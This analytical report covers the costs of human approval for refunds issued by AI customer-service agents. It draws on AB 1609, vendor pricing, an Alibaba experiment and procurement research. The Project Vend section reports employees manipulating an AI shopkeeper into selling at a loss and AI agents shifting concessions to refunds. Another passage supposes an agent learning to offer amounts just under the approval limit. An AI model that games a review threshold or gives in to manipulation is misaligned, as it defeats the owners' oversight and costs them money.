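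Paying half the requests without review would also cost the firm about $250 to $1,400 a month in net savings, depending on how expensive the waiting turned out to be. The comparison would already include customers lost because approvers wrongly refused their refunds, so the firm shouldn't count those losses again under wrongful refusals.

### The delay cost at the invented firm

Delay costs the invented firm money through lost customers and repeat contacts. The shares in this table are assumptions, as are the $80 value of a customer and the $1 cost of a contact.

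| | Short wait | Overnight wait |
|---|---|---|
| Customers lost | 1% | 6% |
| Cost of lost customers, at $80 each | $0.80 | $4.80 |
| Customers who contact the firm again | 20% | 70% |
| Cost of repeat contacts, at $1 each | $0.20 | $0.70 |
| Delay cost per held request | $1.00 | $5.50 |
| Full cost of a review | $4.50 | $9.00 |
| Break-even amount | $250 | $500 |

The full cost of a review is the cost of waiting plus $3.50 for labor and wrongful refusals. An overnight wait doubles that full cost, even though the approver does the same work.

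If every held request waited overnight, the monthly gain from a $250 threshold would fall from $2,745 to $495. A $1,000 threshold would then do better, with a gain of $900, because reviews of refunds between $250 and $1,000 would lose an average of $0.90 each.

With requests spread evenly around the clock, only about three-quarters arrive when the office is closed. If those wait overnight and the rest wait briefly, the average delay cost is about $4.40 and the break-even amount is about $440. These figures ignore the Monday backlog, which would raise both slightly.

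Lost customers account for most of the delay cost, so errors in estimating how many leave matter most. The break-even amount for an overnight wait is $500 if 6% of customers leave, about $320 if 2% leave, and about $770 if 12% leave. Raising the cost of a repeat contact from $1 to $3 increases the $500 amount only to about $580.

The $80 should be the profit the firm expects from the customer's future orders, because counting all the lost revenue would overstate the loss. That figure may well be too low for customers who request large refunds, since they have often placed large orders. If these customers are worth $200 each, the overnight break-even amount rises to $900.

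A firm shouldn't count refunds that customers stop pursuing as savings, because it still owes the money on legitimate requests. Counting them would also make slower approvals look more profitable as more customers gave up.

On these figures, with a $250 threshold, the invented firm would save about $1,700 a month if every overnight wait became a short one. Covering all the hours when the office is closed would cost about $20,000 a month at $36 an hour. Night cover makes sense only if the approver has other work to do, or if the firm can share one with a team that already works nights.

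### California's 15-minute rule

For large firms, a long wait may soon also carry a legal risk. California's AB 1609 takes effect on January 1, 2027, as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide and protects customers whose account address is in California.

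During regular business hours, a covered firm must give customers a simple way to ask for a person. It must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or set a specific appointment within one business day. After the customer reaches a person, the firm must try to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and the total wait, including escalation queues, to an hour.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. A firm meets the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to comply with the law, so a single late answer won't necessarily lead to a penalty. The law also makes exceptions for emergencies and outages.

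The hypothetical firm's AI agent issues about $8.6 million in refunds a year. The law would cover the firm only if those refunds were less than about 1.7% of its revenue.

It is unclear how AB 1609 applies when an AI agent holds a refund for human approval. The law defines a customer service agent as a natural person, so talking to an AI doesn't count as reaching one. If the customer never asks for a person, the 15-minute and one-hour limits don't seem to apply, however long the refund is delayed.

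If the customer does ask, the law doesn't explicitly require the person who answers to be able to approve the refund. An employee who can only confirm that the request is under review might be enough.

It is harder to tell whether the one-hour limit applies to refunds awaiting approval. The limit covers "cumulative hold or wait times or escalation queues", and a line of refunds waiting for an approver could be an escalation queue. If the hour keeps running after the conversation ends, holding a refund overnight would exceed the limit. But the official digest at the top of the bill describes this part as limiting "telephonic hold times", which suggests that lawmakers had callers on hold in mind. The digest isn't part of the operative law, so either reading seems possible.

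A cautious firm could let the employees who answer these requests approve refunds. It could also schedule a call for the next business day and have an approver decide beforehand. The invented firm's approver, who works from nine to five on weekdays, might not cover enough hours, because the law's definition of regular business hours refers to ten hours a day over five days or eight hours a day over seven.

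### What businesses objected to

The bill originally had much tighter limits. Earlier versions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that lawmakers first proposed connecting customers to a person within five minutes. Another early provision limited holds to five minutes each and ten minutes in total. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the response times too rigid.

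Business groups made a more detailed case in an April letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026). They argued that rushed employees would make more mistakes and miss more fraud, and that new employees often need a supervisor's help, which lengthens hold times. Refund approvers with long queues are also under pressure to rush. But the objection is weaker against the final law, which allows waits of up to an hour and lets firms book appointments.

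The coalition wrote again in June, in California Chamber of Commerce's *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA AB 1609* (2026), after several rounds of amendments. The final law answers some of the objections in the two letters:

| Objection | Final law |
|---|---|
| Holds of five minutes, and ten in total, are too short | Allows 15 minutes per wait and an hour in total |
| Online businesses would have to offer phone support | Doesn't require it if they have no phone service and offer another prompt way to reach a person |
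| Firms would need enough staff for peak demand at all times | Allows an appointment within one business day |
| It is hard to tell which customers live in California | Uses the customer's account address |
| Outages and power shutoffs might not count as exceptions | Lists both as exceptions |
| Any employee might count, or only one who can solve the problem | Doesn't specify |
| Penalties could apply to every customer or call | Doesn't rule this out |

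The most important open question for refund approvals is probably which employees count. If only employees who can solve the problem count, a firm would need people with approval powers available throughout its business hours.

Software companies also objected to how the law exempts business customers. In August, BSA's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) warned that a company might have to build separate support channels for business customers, because the exemption depends on which channel the customer uses. The final law kept this channel-based exemption. A firm that handles refunds for consumers and businesses in the same chat would be safest applying the time limits to both.

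### Refunds with a legal deadline

AB 1609 sets no deadline for paying a refund, but other laws do. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a seller has 14 days to return the money after a customer cancels an online purchase during the cooling-off period. The seller can usually wait until the goods arrive or the customer proves having sent them.

The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations also allow 14 days for these refunds, normally counted from when the seller receives the goods or the customer proves they were sent. For faulty goods, the Consumer Rights Act gives the seller 14 days from the day it agrees that the customer is entitled to a refund. An AI agent that tells a customer "you're entitled to your money back" might start that 14-day period before an approver has seen the request.

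In the United States, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gives airlines that owe refunds for cancelled or significantly changed flights seven business days to refund credit card purchases and 20 days to refund other payments. Lawmakers can change these rules, so a firm should check the current version in each place where it sells.

A 14-day deadline leaves plenty of time for the invented firm, where the average wait is about 16 hours, unless everyone forgets a request. A firm that relied on Stripe's 14-day expiry notice could learn about a forgotten refund on the day it was due, or later. The software should store the legal deadline with the request and send the request to a manager at least several days before that deadline, because the payment also takes time.

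These deadlines apply only to refunds that the firm owes by law. If an AI agent proposes a $40 credit as an apology, the firm usually has no duty or deadline to pay it, unless the agent has already promised it. A person can review the credit before the agent mentions it, so the customer isn't waiting for anything. With no delay cost and its other inputs unchanged, the invented firm's break-even amount for such a credit would be about $194 instead of $250.

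The firm should have its software record whether each request is for a refund the firm owes or a goodwill payment. If nobody answers a request in time, the firm can let a goodwill payment lapse without harming the customer, as long as it hasn't promised the payment. A refund the firm owes has to reach someone with authority to approve or reject it before the deadline.

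## When approval work uses up the savings from automation

The automation saving is the cost of a person handling a request minus the cost of an AI agent handling it, before approval costs. At the hypothetical firm, a person costs $4.00 per request and the agent costs $1.00, so automation saves $3.00 per request, or $30,000 a month on 10,000 requests.

Reviews eat into this. One review costs $4.50 in labor, delay and wrongful refusals, which cancels the saving on one and a half requests. The whole saving is gone when

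review share = automation saving per request / full cost per review

For the invented firm this is $3.00 / $4.50, or 67%. If approvers see more than two-thirds of all requests, the agent and the approvers together cost more than the staff they replaced.

| Approval threshold | Review share | Review cost | Saving left | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.5% | $225 | $29,775 | $1,350 |
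| $250 | 5% | $2,250 | $27,750 | $4,995 |
| $100 | 15% | $6,750 | $23,250 | $7,695 |
| $50 | 35% | $15,750 | $14,250 | $10,215 |
| $25 | 60% | $27,000 | $3,000 | $11,790 |
| $0 | 100% | $45,000 | −$15,000 | $12,870 |

The 67% figure is a bad guide to where the threshold should be. At $50 the firm keeps almost half of its saving, so the project still looks financially sound, even though the reviews cost far more than the losses they prevent. The firm can use the break-even amount to decide which refunds to review, since the vanishing point only shows whether the agent is still worth having.

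The break-even review share also depends on how long held requests wait. If every held request waited overnight, each review would cost $9.00, and the savings would disappear once 33% of requests went to review. A $50 threshold would then leave the firm $1,500 a month worse off than having no agent.

However, 67% is a little too low. It includes the cost of approvers' delays and wrongful refusals, while the $4.00 for staff covers only their working time. Staff also keep customers waiting and turn down refunds they should pay. If that also cost $1.50 a request, the saving would be $4.50, and approval work would use it all up only if a person reviewed every refund.

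### What staff would have paid anyway

The last two columns of the table use different baselines. The saving is relative to having staff handle every request, while the prevented loss is relative to using the agent without review. Adding $27,750 and $4,995 would be correct only if staff would have paid every unwarranted refund that the agent would pay.

Staff would presumably pay out less in unwarranted refunds than the agent does. If they caught 60% of unwarranted refunds, as the approvers do, they would pay out $8,580 a month in unwarranted refunds. The agent with a $250 threshold pays out $16,455, which is $7,875 more. After subtracting that difference, the agent's advantage over staff is $19,875 a month.

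Managers can also make the opposite mistake and count all $16,455 in unwarranted refunds against the agent, even though staff believe some false stories too. Even compared with staff who paid no unwarranted refunds, the agent would save a net $11,295. The best threshold is $250 with either comparison, because the amount staff would have paid in unwarranted refunds is the same at every threshold.

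A firm that had staff issue refunds before it bought an agent can estimate how much they lost to unwarranted refunds by rechecking a sample against the policy it applies to the agent. Until it has done so, it should list prevented losses separately from savings. The savings figure comes mostly from invoices and payroll, while the prevented-loss figure depends on the share of refunds that are unwarranted and the share of those that approvers catch, which few firms have measured. If the firm adds the two figures, a wrong guess about prevented losses can hide a real deficit.

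### What people cost

The $36 an hour for an approver is invented but realistic for the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* gives a median wage of $21.53 an hour in May 2025, and $17.96 in retail. Supervisors of office and administrative staff earn a median of $33.41, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*.

The government's wage survey leaves out the cost of benefits (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). Wages made up 69.9% of private employers' compensation costs per hour worked in March 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation*, 2026). Dividing an hourly wage by 0.699 therefore gives a rough estimate of the full hourly cost, though customer service jobs may well have smaller benefits than the average job.

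| Approver | Hourly wage | Full hourly cost | Labor per five-minute review | Break-even amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail representative | $17.96 | $25.69 | $2.14 | $202 |
| Median representative | $21.53 | $30.80 | $2.57 | $226 |
| Invented firm | – | $36.00 | $3.00 | $250 |
| Office supervisor | $33.41 | $47.80 | $3.98 | $305 |

A supervisor costs 86% more than a retail representative, but using one raises the break-even amount by only about 50%, because delay and wrongful refusals cost the same whoever does the review. The extra pay is easy to justify if supervisors are better at catching unwarranted refunds. With a $250 threshold, the average held refund at the invented firm is $555. A supervisor costs $1.42 more per review than the median representative, and would earn that back by catching about 69% of unwarranted refunds instead of 60%. Delay is a more serious problem, because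 supervisors are often in meetings and held requests wait until they are free.

The $4.00 cost of having a person handle a request pays for just under eight minutes of the median representative's time. The saving from automation depends heavily on this handling time. If a typical refund took a representative 12 minutes, because the warehouse has to confirm something or the customer needs calming down, it would cost $6.16. The agent would then save $5.16 per request, which is more than a review costs, so even reviewing every request would not use up the saving.

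All of this assumes that the firm stops paying for the time it saves. At $30.80 an hour, $40,000 a month pays for about 1,300 hours, or eight full-time employees. If they stay on the payroll with little to do, the firm has bought an agent without saving any money. The firm could let them go, but it may later need some of them back. The Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* mentions that Klarna, the payments company, replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024 and later brought people back because the AI struggled with complex problems.

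### What AI agents cost

The agent's $1.00 is close to the $0.99 that Fin, formerly Intercom, charges per outcome, which is usually a conversation in which the customer asks for no further help. The AWS marketplace lists a price of $1.50 for each request resolved by an agent from Zendesk, another customer service company. *Agentforce Pricing* lists Salesforce's agents at $2 per conversation, or about $0.10 in credits for each ordinary action, such as looking up an order. At the second rate, a refund that took five actions would cost about $0.50.

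If the invented firm paid these prices on every request, including the ones that approvers review, the share of requests they could review before its saving disappeared would vary considerably with the price.

| Price | Cost per request | Saving per request | Review share at which it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, five actions | $0.50 | $3.50 | 78% |
| Fin | $0.99 | $3.01 | 67% |
| Zendesk | $1.50 | $2.50 | 56% |
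| Salesforce, per conversation | $2.00 | $2.00 | 44% |

These are list prices, and large customers often negotiate. Zendesk tells customers to ask its sales staff what they will pay. The Salesforce credits also leave out some other charges, such as those for data services.

Vendors differ on whether they charge when a person finishes the job, which affects the cost of approvals. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Fin charges $0.99 when it completes a procedure that the firm has set up to end in a handoff to a person. A firm that builds its threshold into such a procedure pays for both the agent and the approver. Fin doesn't charge when an account-wide escalation rule sends the conversation to staff. The same $250 limit could therefore add $0.99 in Fin fees to each held request or add nothing, depending on whether the firm puts it in a procedure or an escalation rule.

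Under its pricing tiers since May 2026, Zendesk has not charged when an agent helps but a human employee completes the resolution. If the invented firm paid Zendesk's $1.50 only for requests that no one reviewed, automation would save it money until 83% of requests were reviewed, instead of 56%. However, it isn't obvious that an approver counts. An employee who takes over the chat has clearly completed the resolution, but one who clicks "approve" in another program while the agent handles the whole conversation may not have.

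Prices may also rise. Gartner (2026), a research firm, predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved request by 2030, because data centers are getting more expensive, vendors will stop subsidizing their prices, and firms will give agents harder work that uses more computing. A forecast that far ahead deserves little weight on its own, but it is a useful stress test. At $3.00 a request, the invented firm's saving would be $1.00 and would disappear at a review share of 22%. With a $100 threshold, the firm would still save $3,250 a month, but with a $50 threshold it would lose $5,750. The break-even amount would stay at $250 because it doesn't depend on the agent's price.

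### Paying for an approver's whole month

Labor costs $3.00 per review only if the approver has other useful work between reviews. If the hypothetical firm hires someone only to approve refunds, it pays for 160 hours a month at $36 an hour, or $5,760, however many requests arrive.

| Approval threshold | Reviews a month | Labor per review | Net result, dedicated approver | Net result, approver with other work |
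|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50 | $115.20 | −$4,485 | +$1,125 |
| $250 | 500 | $11.52 | −$1,515 | +$2,745 |
| $100 | 1,500 | $3.84 | −$315 | +$945 |

Each net result is the loss prevented minus the cost of labor, delay and wrongful refusals. With a dedicated approver, the net result is negative at every threshold in the table. At $250, the last two columns differ by $4,260, which is the approver's pay for the 118 hours a month with nothing to review.

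A manager who sees that each review costs $11.52 will want to reduce that figure, and the quickest way is to send the approver more refunds. Lowering the threshold to $100 cuts it to $3.84. This makes some sense, because once the firm has committed to the salary, each extra review costs only $1.50 for delay and wrongful refusals, and the break-even amount falls to about $83. But the firm would hold a thousand more refunds a month and still lose $315, compared with $1,515 before. Giving the approver other work instead would turn the $1,515 loss into a gain of $2,745.

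A dedicated approver pays for themselves once a firm has about 680 refunds over $250 to review each month. A firm slightly more than a third larger than this one could therefore afford its own approver, while smaller firms need to share one.

### Interruptions and rereading

The obvious people to share the approval work with are the staff who handle conversations the agent can't. But an approver who breaks off from another customer needs time to remember where they were. There don't seem to be any published measurements of this time for refund approvals, so a firm would have to measure it itself.

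If it takes two minutes, a review uses seven minutes of labor instead of five, its full cost rises to $5.70, and the break-even amount rises from $250 to $317. The saving would disappear at a review share of 53%.

Reviewing requests in batches saves time. With a $250 threshold, the approver gets about 25 requests a day. Stopping for each one would waste 50 minutes, while clearing the queue once an hour would waste 16. Batching therefore saves about $0.82 per request, but it makes the average customer wait an extra half hour. If annoying a customer with that delay costs the firm more than $0.82, the approver should handle each request as it arrives. For requests that have already waited overnight, the extra delay hardly matters.

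The approver also needs time to read the conversation, which the agent has already processed. In the Alibaba experiment described below, the company's side of an average chat ran to about 200 words, not counting the customer's messages. Reading both sides might take a minute or two, which would cost the invented firm $0.60 to $1.20 in labor. If a firm got its five-minute estimate by timing people who looked only at the order record, it should add this reading time.

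A summary would be quicker to review. The Tuck School of Business describes an earlier assistant at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, that gave staff a short synopsis of each customer's problem. For approvals, though, an agent misled by a false story will probably summarize it as fact. It seems safer to have ordinary code show the order and delivery records next to the customer's own words.

### The Alibaba experiment

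*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, published in May 2026, provides the best field evidence on how much human work remains after a firm deploys an AI agent. Alibaba ran the paper's experiment on Taobao from August 15 to 31, 2024, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. It randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent, which handled standardized problems while they continued to answer everything else. The other 345 answered all their chats themselves.

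Software monitored the agent's chats and called in the worker for a technical escalation when the customer wanted something the agent couldn't do, or for an emotional escalation when the customer seemed frustrated or began to doubt who they were talking to. Workers could also step in on their own initiative. In either case, the worker took over the chat and finished it.

The agent finished only 35% of its chats alone. The researchers matched each AI chat with a similar one that a person had handled from the start, and compared them:

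| What happened | Share of AI chats | Change in duration, as published | Change in duration, converted | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.858 |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −0.524 |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | −0.928 |

The two duration columns differ because the paper reports differences in the logarithm of chat length as percentages. This is nearly right for small changes but quite wrong for large ones, so the converted figures are better.

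Across all chats of the kind the agent could take, durations fell by 16.8% as published, or about 15% after conversion, and ratings fell by 0.412 points. The share of customers who came back within a week about the same problem did not clearly change overall, but it rose by six percentage points after emotional escalations.

This looks discouraging for anyone hoping to save money with an agent. People still had to finish 65% of these chats, even though they were the easy ones. By a rough calculation that assumes all four groups would have taken people equally long, the extra time on escalated chats used up more than half of the time saved on the others. If the invented firm had to review 65% of its requests, the reviews would cost $29,250 and leave $750 of its $30,000 saving.

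Alibaba also paid its workers by the chat, and it paid them for these chats even when the AI agent did the talking. Shorter chats therefore didn't lower the wage bill by themselves. A firm that outsources its customer service at a fixed price per case could be in the same position.

But a takeover is much more work than an approval. An approver reads a request and decides, while a worker who takes over has to understand what went wrong, talk to a customer who may already be annoyed, and solve the problem.

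The length of a chat is also a poor measure of the labor in it. The average chat in the experiment lasted 462 seconds, but the worker, who typically had about three chats open at once, was active in it for only 248. People handled about 65% of the exchanges in a chat after a technical escalation and about 43% after an emotional one, and the AI agent handled the rest. A chat could easily last 20% longer and still take less of a person's time than one they had handled alone.

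The system is also old. Alibaba first deployed it in May 2024, and it followed scripted procedures and had to hand over to a person when a customer changed the subject. Agents in late 2026 can handle far more, so the 65% figure is probably a poor guide to how often a current one would need a person to step in. The contrast between the kinds of escalation may hold up better. When the agent simply couldn't do something, people took over fairly early, and customers rated the chat about as highly as one handled by a person throughout.

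Emotional escalations tended to come late, after the customer had already lost patience. Workers then sent fewer messages and offered less help solving the problem. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told the Tuck School of Business that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to win over such a customer.

A refund held for its size is closer to a technical escalation, at least if the hold comes early. The software can check the price as soon as the agent looks up the order. If it waits until the customer has spent ten minutes convincing the agent to grant the refund, the approver's queue will be full of people who thought their refund was settled.

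### Why a well-placed limit leaves most of the saving

In the same experiment, however, workers who supervised the agent got ratings 0.091 points higher on the chats they still handled without the agent, and those chats were 1.8% shorter. They switched away from these customers less often, apparently because the agent had taken over some of their work.

The gain per chat is small, but it applies to the 94% of chats the agent couldn't take, while the loss applies to only 6%. Weighted by those shares, the gain in ratings is more than three times the loss. The measured effect on ratings across all chats was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and chats were 3.2% shorter overall. So Alibaba got faster service with no clear loss of quality, even though the agent needed help most of the time.

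If the invented firm's agent takes the routine refunds, staff will have more attention for customers like the one with a broken wardrobe and three missing screws. Counting only the requests the agent handles would miss this part of automation's benefit. The firm can check for it by comparing those customers' ratings and repeat contacts before and after it starts using the agent, though only random assignment like Alibaba's would rule out other causes.

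Most refunds are small, which is the other reason for optimism. A company can set its own dollar threshold, whereas escalation at Alibaba depended on what the agent could manage, which the company couldn't choose. At the invented firm, a $250 limit sends only 5% of requests to an approver and uses up 7.5% of the automation saving. Even with a dedicated approver who sits idle most of the day, the firm would keep $23,490 of its $30,000 saving.

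This depends on what the firm sells. Suppose a furniture shop has the same costs, but 70% of its refunds are for more than $250. With a $250 threshold, it would spend $1.00 per request on the agent and an average of $3.15 on reviews. The total of $4.15 is more than the $4.00 it would spend on staff, so automation no longer saves money. Raising the threshold to restore the saving would be a mistake, because each of those reviews still prevents more loss than it costs. The shop should make the reviews faster instead. If approvers could decide in two minutes instead of five and still prevent as much loss, the cost per request would fall to $2.89. The shop would then save $1.11 per request without paying any more large refunds unchecked.

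## What happens when the limit becomes known

The invented firm's flat 3% rate of unwarranted refunds is reasonable only while customers don't know the approval threshold, and they can easily find it out. A customer who gets $240 back in seconds in March and waits overnight for $260 in April has a good idea where the limit is, and can tell other people.

Once customers know the limit, requests tend to cluster just below it. Some people ask for a little less than they otherwise would, and others split a large claim into several smaller ones. Compensation can also shift to forms the limit doesn't cover, such as store credit. Some of this behavior is honest. If the limit is $250, a customer who is owed $260 may gladly take $249 today to avoid waiting for approval.

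No one seems to have published measurements of what happens when a refund limit becomes known. The best evidence comes from government purchasing, where officials face strict rules above a set amount and much looser ones below it.

### How purchases gather below a limit

In July 2006, the Czech Republic let public officials skip open auctions for smaller purchases. For construction work valued at less than 20 million koruna (about $1 million), an official could choose at least five firms and invite only those to bid. The officials estimated the value of each project themselves. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that contracts began to cluster just below the new limits.

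Palguta's *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules* (2016), a dissertation that includes an earlier version of the study, covers more than 45,000 purchases from 2005 to 2010. After the reform, the number of contracts in the 250,000 koruna just below the limit rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. By a rough calculation, officials had manipulated about 11% of the contracts they awarded under the simpler procedure. Contracts began to cluster below the limit immediately for goods and services, and within about six months for construction.

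American officials behaved similarly. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Below the limit, officials could buy on the basis of informal quotes, while most purchases above it required a written evaluation plan and formal scoring of proposals. When the government raised the limit from $100,000 to $150,000 in fiscal 2011, the spike in contracts moved with it, though for a year there were spikes at both amounts.

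Federal rules forbid splitting a large purchase to stay under the limit, and Carril found little sign that officials were doing so. The clustering looked almost the same among offices that bought from a supplier only once in the year. The total number of purchases also rose after the limit went up, when an end to splitting should have reduced it.

Splitting may be more common at higher limits. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, used national purchasing records from Colombia, where each buyer faces two limits and the upper one is ten times the lower. Near the lower limit, officials mostly lowered the estimated value slightly. Near the upper one, they seem mostly to have split purchases. Ivars and Olave Cruz attribute this to the paperwork each extra purchase requires, which makes splitting worthwhile only when each piece is large.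 A customer who splits a refund claim needs only another chat with an agent that answers immediately, so splitting could start at much smaller amounts.

### What a limit prevents and what it obstructs

Carril also asks whether the American limit was set at the right level. Raising it led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth over $500 million. About two-thirds of the increase in contracts above the old limit came from purchases officials would otherwise have dropped, and the rest from contracts they would otherwise have kept under it.

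The looser rules didn't make the work worse. Contracts that newly qualified for the simple procedure had about $2,800 less in cost overruns on average, and their delays were nearly six days shorter. Some of the improvement could come from a change in which contracts were in the group, though Carril gives good reasons to think most of it doesn't.

To find the best limit, Carril builds a model with two types of officials. Aligned officials bargain for the government, while misaligned ones overpay because they are corrupt or careless. Strict rules stop the overpayment but cost an average of $12,800 per contract in compliance. The model fits the data best when aligned officials handle 82% of purchases, which puts the best limit at $295,000, or about $345,000 in 2019 dollars. As with the break-even amount, a check with a fixed cost is worth more on a larger payment.

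The estimate relies on contracts between $50,000 and $200,000, so $295,000 is well outside the data. It also treats the share of misaligned officials as fixed, although a higher limit makes abuse more rewarding and may attract more of it. The actual limit rose from $250,000 to $350,000 in a 2025 inflation adjustment (Department of Energy, 2025), but that increase was not a test of the model.

Evidence from other countries is less favorable to loose limits. Palguta and Pertold found that manipulated Czech contracts were three times as likely to go to firms with hidden owners. Castro Mendez, Yarygina and Villalba Ortega found that after Chile relaxed its purchasing rules during the pandemic, purchasing was faster, but unit prices were higher on larger contracts and stable on smaller ones. So contracts can cluster below a limit because honest people are avoiding paperwork or because dishonest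 people are avoiding scrutiny, and counting the contracts isn't enough to tell which.

### From purchases to refunds

The response to a known limit would probably be as fast for refunds, and the cluster would probably still move with the limit, but the percentages don't carry over. Czech officials could read the limit in the law and write down almost any estimate, whereas a customer has to guess the limit and usually can't claim more than the price of the order. Clustering should therefore be strongest where the amount is open to argument, as with partial refunds for damage.

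A smaller amount also means something different for a refund than for a government contract. An official who gets a $110,000 job done for $100,000 may have saved the government $10,000. But if a customer who is owed $260 settles for $249, the firm has underpaid an honest person by $11 and shouldn't count that as a saving.

The AI agent may be the closest match to a purchasing official, because it proposes the amount. Even if no customer knows the limit, an agent that remembers past cases could learn that offers of $249 go through immediately while offers of $260 wait for approval, and start offering $249.

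A firm can look for clustering by comparing the number of refunds just below the limit with counts from before the limit existed. It needs the earlier counts because many shops price goods at $249, so refunds may have always clustered there. The Czech data had a similar problem, since officials favored round millions even before the reform. If the invented firm used to pay about 60 refunds a month between $225 and $250 and now pays 110, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The firm should then recheck a sample of those refunds before changing the limit.

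### The AI manager that swapped discounts for refunds

A limit on one kind of concession can shift losses to another kind. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices. In the first phase, employees had talked Claudius into selling goods at a loss. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then made several changes, including adding a second AI agent as Claudius's manager. In one message, the manager told Claudius that it had to approve all financial decisions and that every price needed a margin of at least 50%.

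After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times that many. The two agents may have turned to refunds because of the rule on margins, since a refund doesn't change the listed price, but Anthropic didn't test this.

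These are counts, not dollar amounts, so they don't show whether the shop gave away more or less in total. It could have given away more. Suppose a shop grants 100 discounts of $5, 20 refunds of $20 and 10 store credits of $20 in a month, for a total of $1,100. After the same percentage changes, it would grant $100 in discounts, $1,200 in refunds and $400 in credits, for a total of $1,700. If the shop tracked only discounts, it would see a drop from $500 to $100 and miss the $600 increase in the total.

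An approval threshold should count every kind of concession, including replacements and waived fees. Face value is the easiest measure. Cost to the firm is more accurate but requires an estimate for each kind of concession.

The shop is weak evidence about approval in general. The customers were employees who enjoyed tricking the agent. Anthropic notes that they had begun to tire of asking for deals, which may explain part of the fall in discounts. Anthropic also changed the agent's tools and instructions during the same period. The setup has since expanded to AI-run stores and cafés, as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

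Most importantly, the approver was an AI. Anthropic notes that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A story that fools one is likely to fool the other, whereas a human approver at least makes different mistakes.

A weak AI approver might still be worth having as an extra check because it costs little. Suppose one costs the invented firm five cents per review, makes nobody wait, and wrongly refuses refunds as rarely as a person does. Even if it caught only 10% of unwarranted refunds, it would pay for itself on refunds above about $183. But the firm would gain only $0.80 from it on a $450 refund, compared with $3.60 from a human approver, so the firm shouldn't use it to replace people on large refunds.

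### The invented firm after its limit leaks

Suppose customers learn about the invented firm's $250 limit, and the unwarranted rate for refunds of $100–250 doubles from 3% to 6%. The break-even amount for that band falls from $250 to $125. Reviewing the band's average refund of $150 still costs $4.50 but now prevents $5.40 of loss, for a net gain of $0.90 instead of a net loss of $1.80. The firm also pays out another $4,500 a month in unwarranted refunds.

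Setting the threshold at $100, so that the whole band is reviewed, would gain $900 a month, but customers can learn the new limit too. If false claims then moved below $100 and doubled the unwarranted rate for refunds of $50–100, the firm would lose an extra $4,200 a month on those refunds. Reviewing them as well would cost more than it saved, because the average refund in that range is $70 and reviewing it would prevent only $2.52 in losses.

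The result depends on whether the extra false claims are all new or include large ones that people have reduced to fit under the limit. The table's last column assumes that people reduce every false claim above the limit in this way and that new claims make up the rest of the increase. All amounts are monthly and relative to a firm with no reviews and a 3% unwarranted rate.

| Approval threshold | Limit unknown | Limit known, extra false claims all new | Limit known, large false claims shrink |
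|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | +$2,745 | −$1,755 | +$1,575 |
| $100 | +$945 | −$3,255 | +$1,875 |

Once customers have adjusted, lowering the threshold from $250 to $100 costs the firm $1,500 a month in one case and gains it $300 a month in the other, instead of the apparent gain of $900.

Without a limit, people making false claims would have no reason to keep them small, so the negative figures don't justify dropping it. In the last column, the approvers never see a false claim, as Townsend's theory of costly checks predicts. A manager who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that the approvers were useless.

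### Totals, budgets and rate limits

The most direct way to counter splitting is to add up each customer's refunds over a period, say 30 days, and hold for human approval any request that would take the total above the limit. The period should roll forward each day, because if the total reset on the first of the month, customers could split a claim across that date. Adding up claims within a single order is easier and catches the simplest cases.

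Thresholds on a customer's total refunds also delay honest customers. Someone who furnishes an apartment and receives three damaged parcels has good reason to make three claims. Suppose a customer who has already received $180 this month asks for another $90. Reviewing that request still costs $4.50, so it saves money only if more than about 8% of such requests are unwarranted. That may well be true of customers with several recent refunds, but the firm should check.

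The harder problem is deciding who counts as one customer. If the firm matches accounts only by email address, a person with two addresses gets two allowances. If it matches them by street address, everyone in a large apartment building may share a single allowance.

A daily budget for the agent as a whole caps its total unreviewed payments, which a limit on single refunds doesn't do, and it works without identifying anybody. With a $250 threshold, the invented firm's agent pays about $14,600 a day without review. If the budget were one and a half times that amount, a false story that spread across hundreds of accounts could add at most about $7,300 to a normal day's payments.

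The drawback is that requests pile up for human approval after the budget runs out. If the agent reached its budget at 6 p.m., about 80 more requests would arrive by midnight even at the normal rate, and the approver would need more than six hours to clear them. Nearly all of those customers would be honest. A firm could also hit the budget because of a faulty product or the January returns season, or because someone deliberately used it up. It seems best to alert a person at a lower figure, perhaps 120% of a normal day's refunds, and keep the automatic stop for emergencies.

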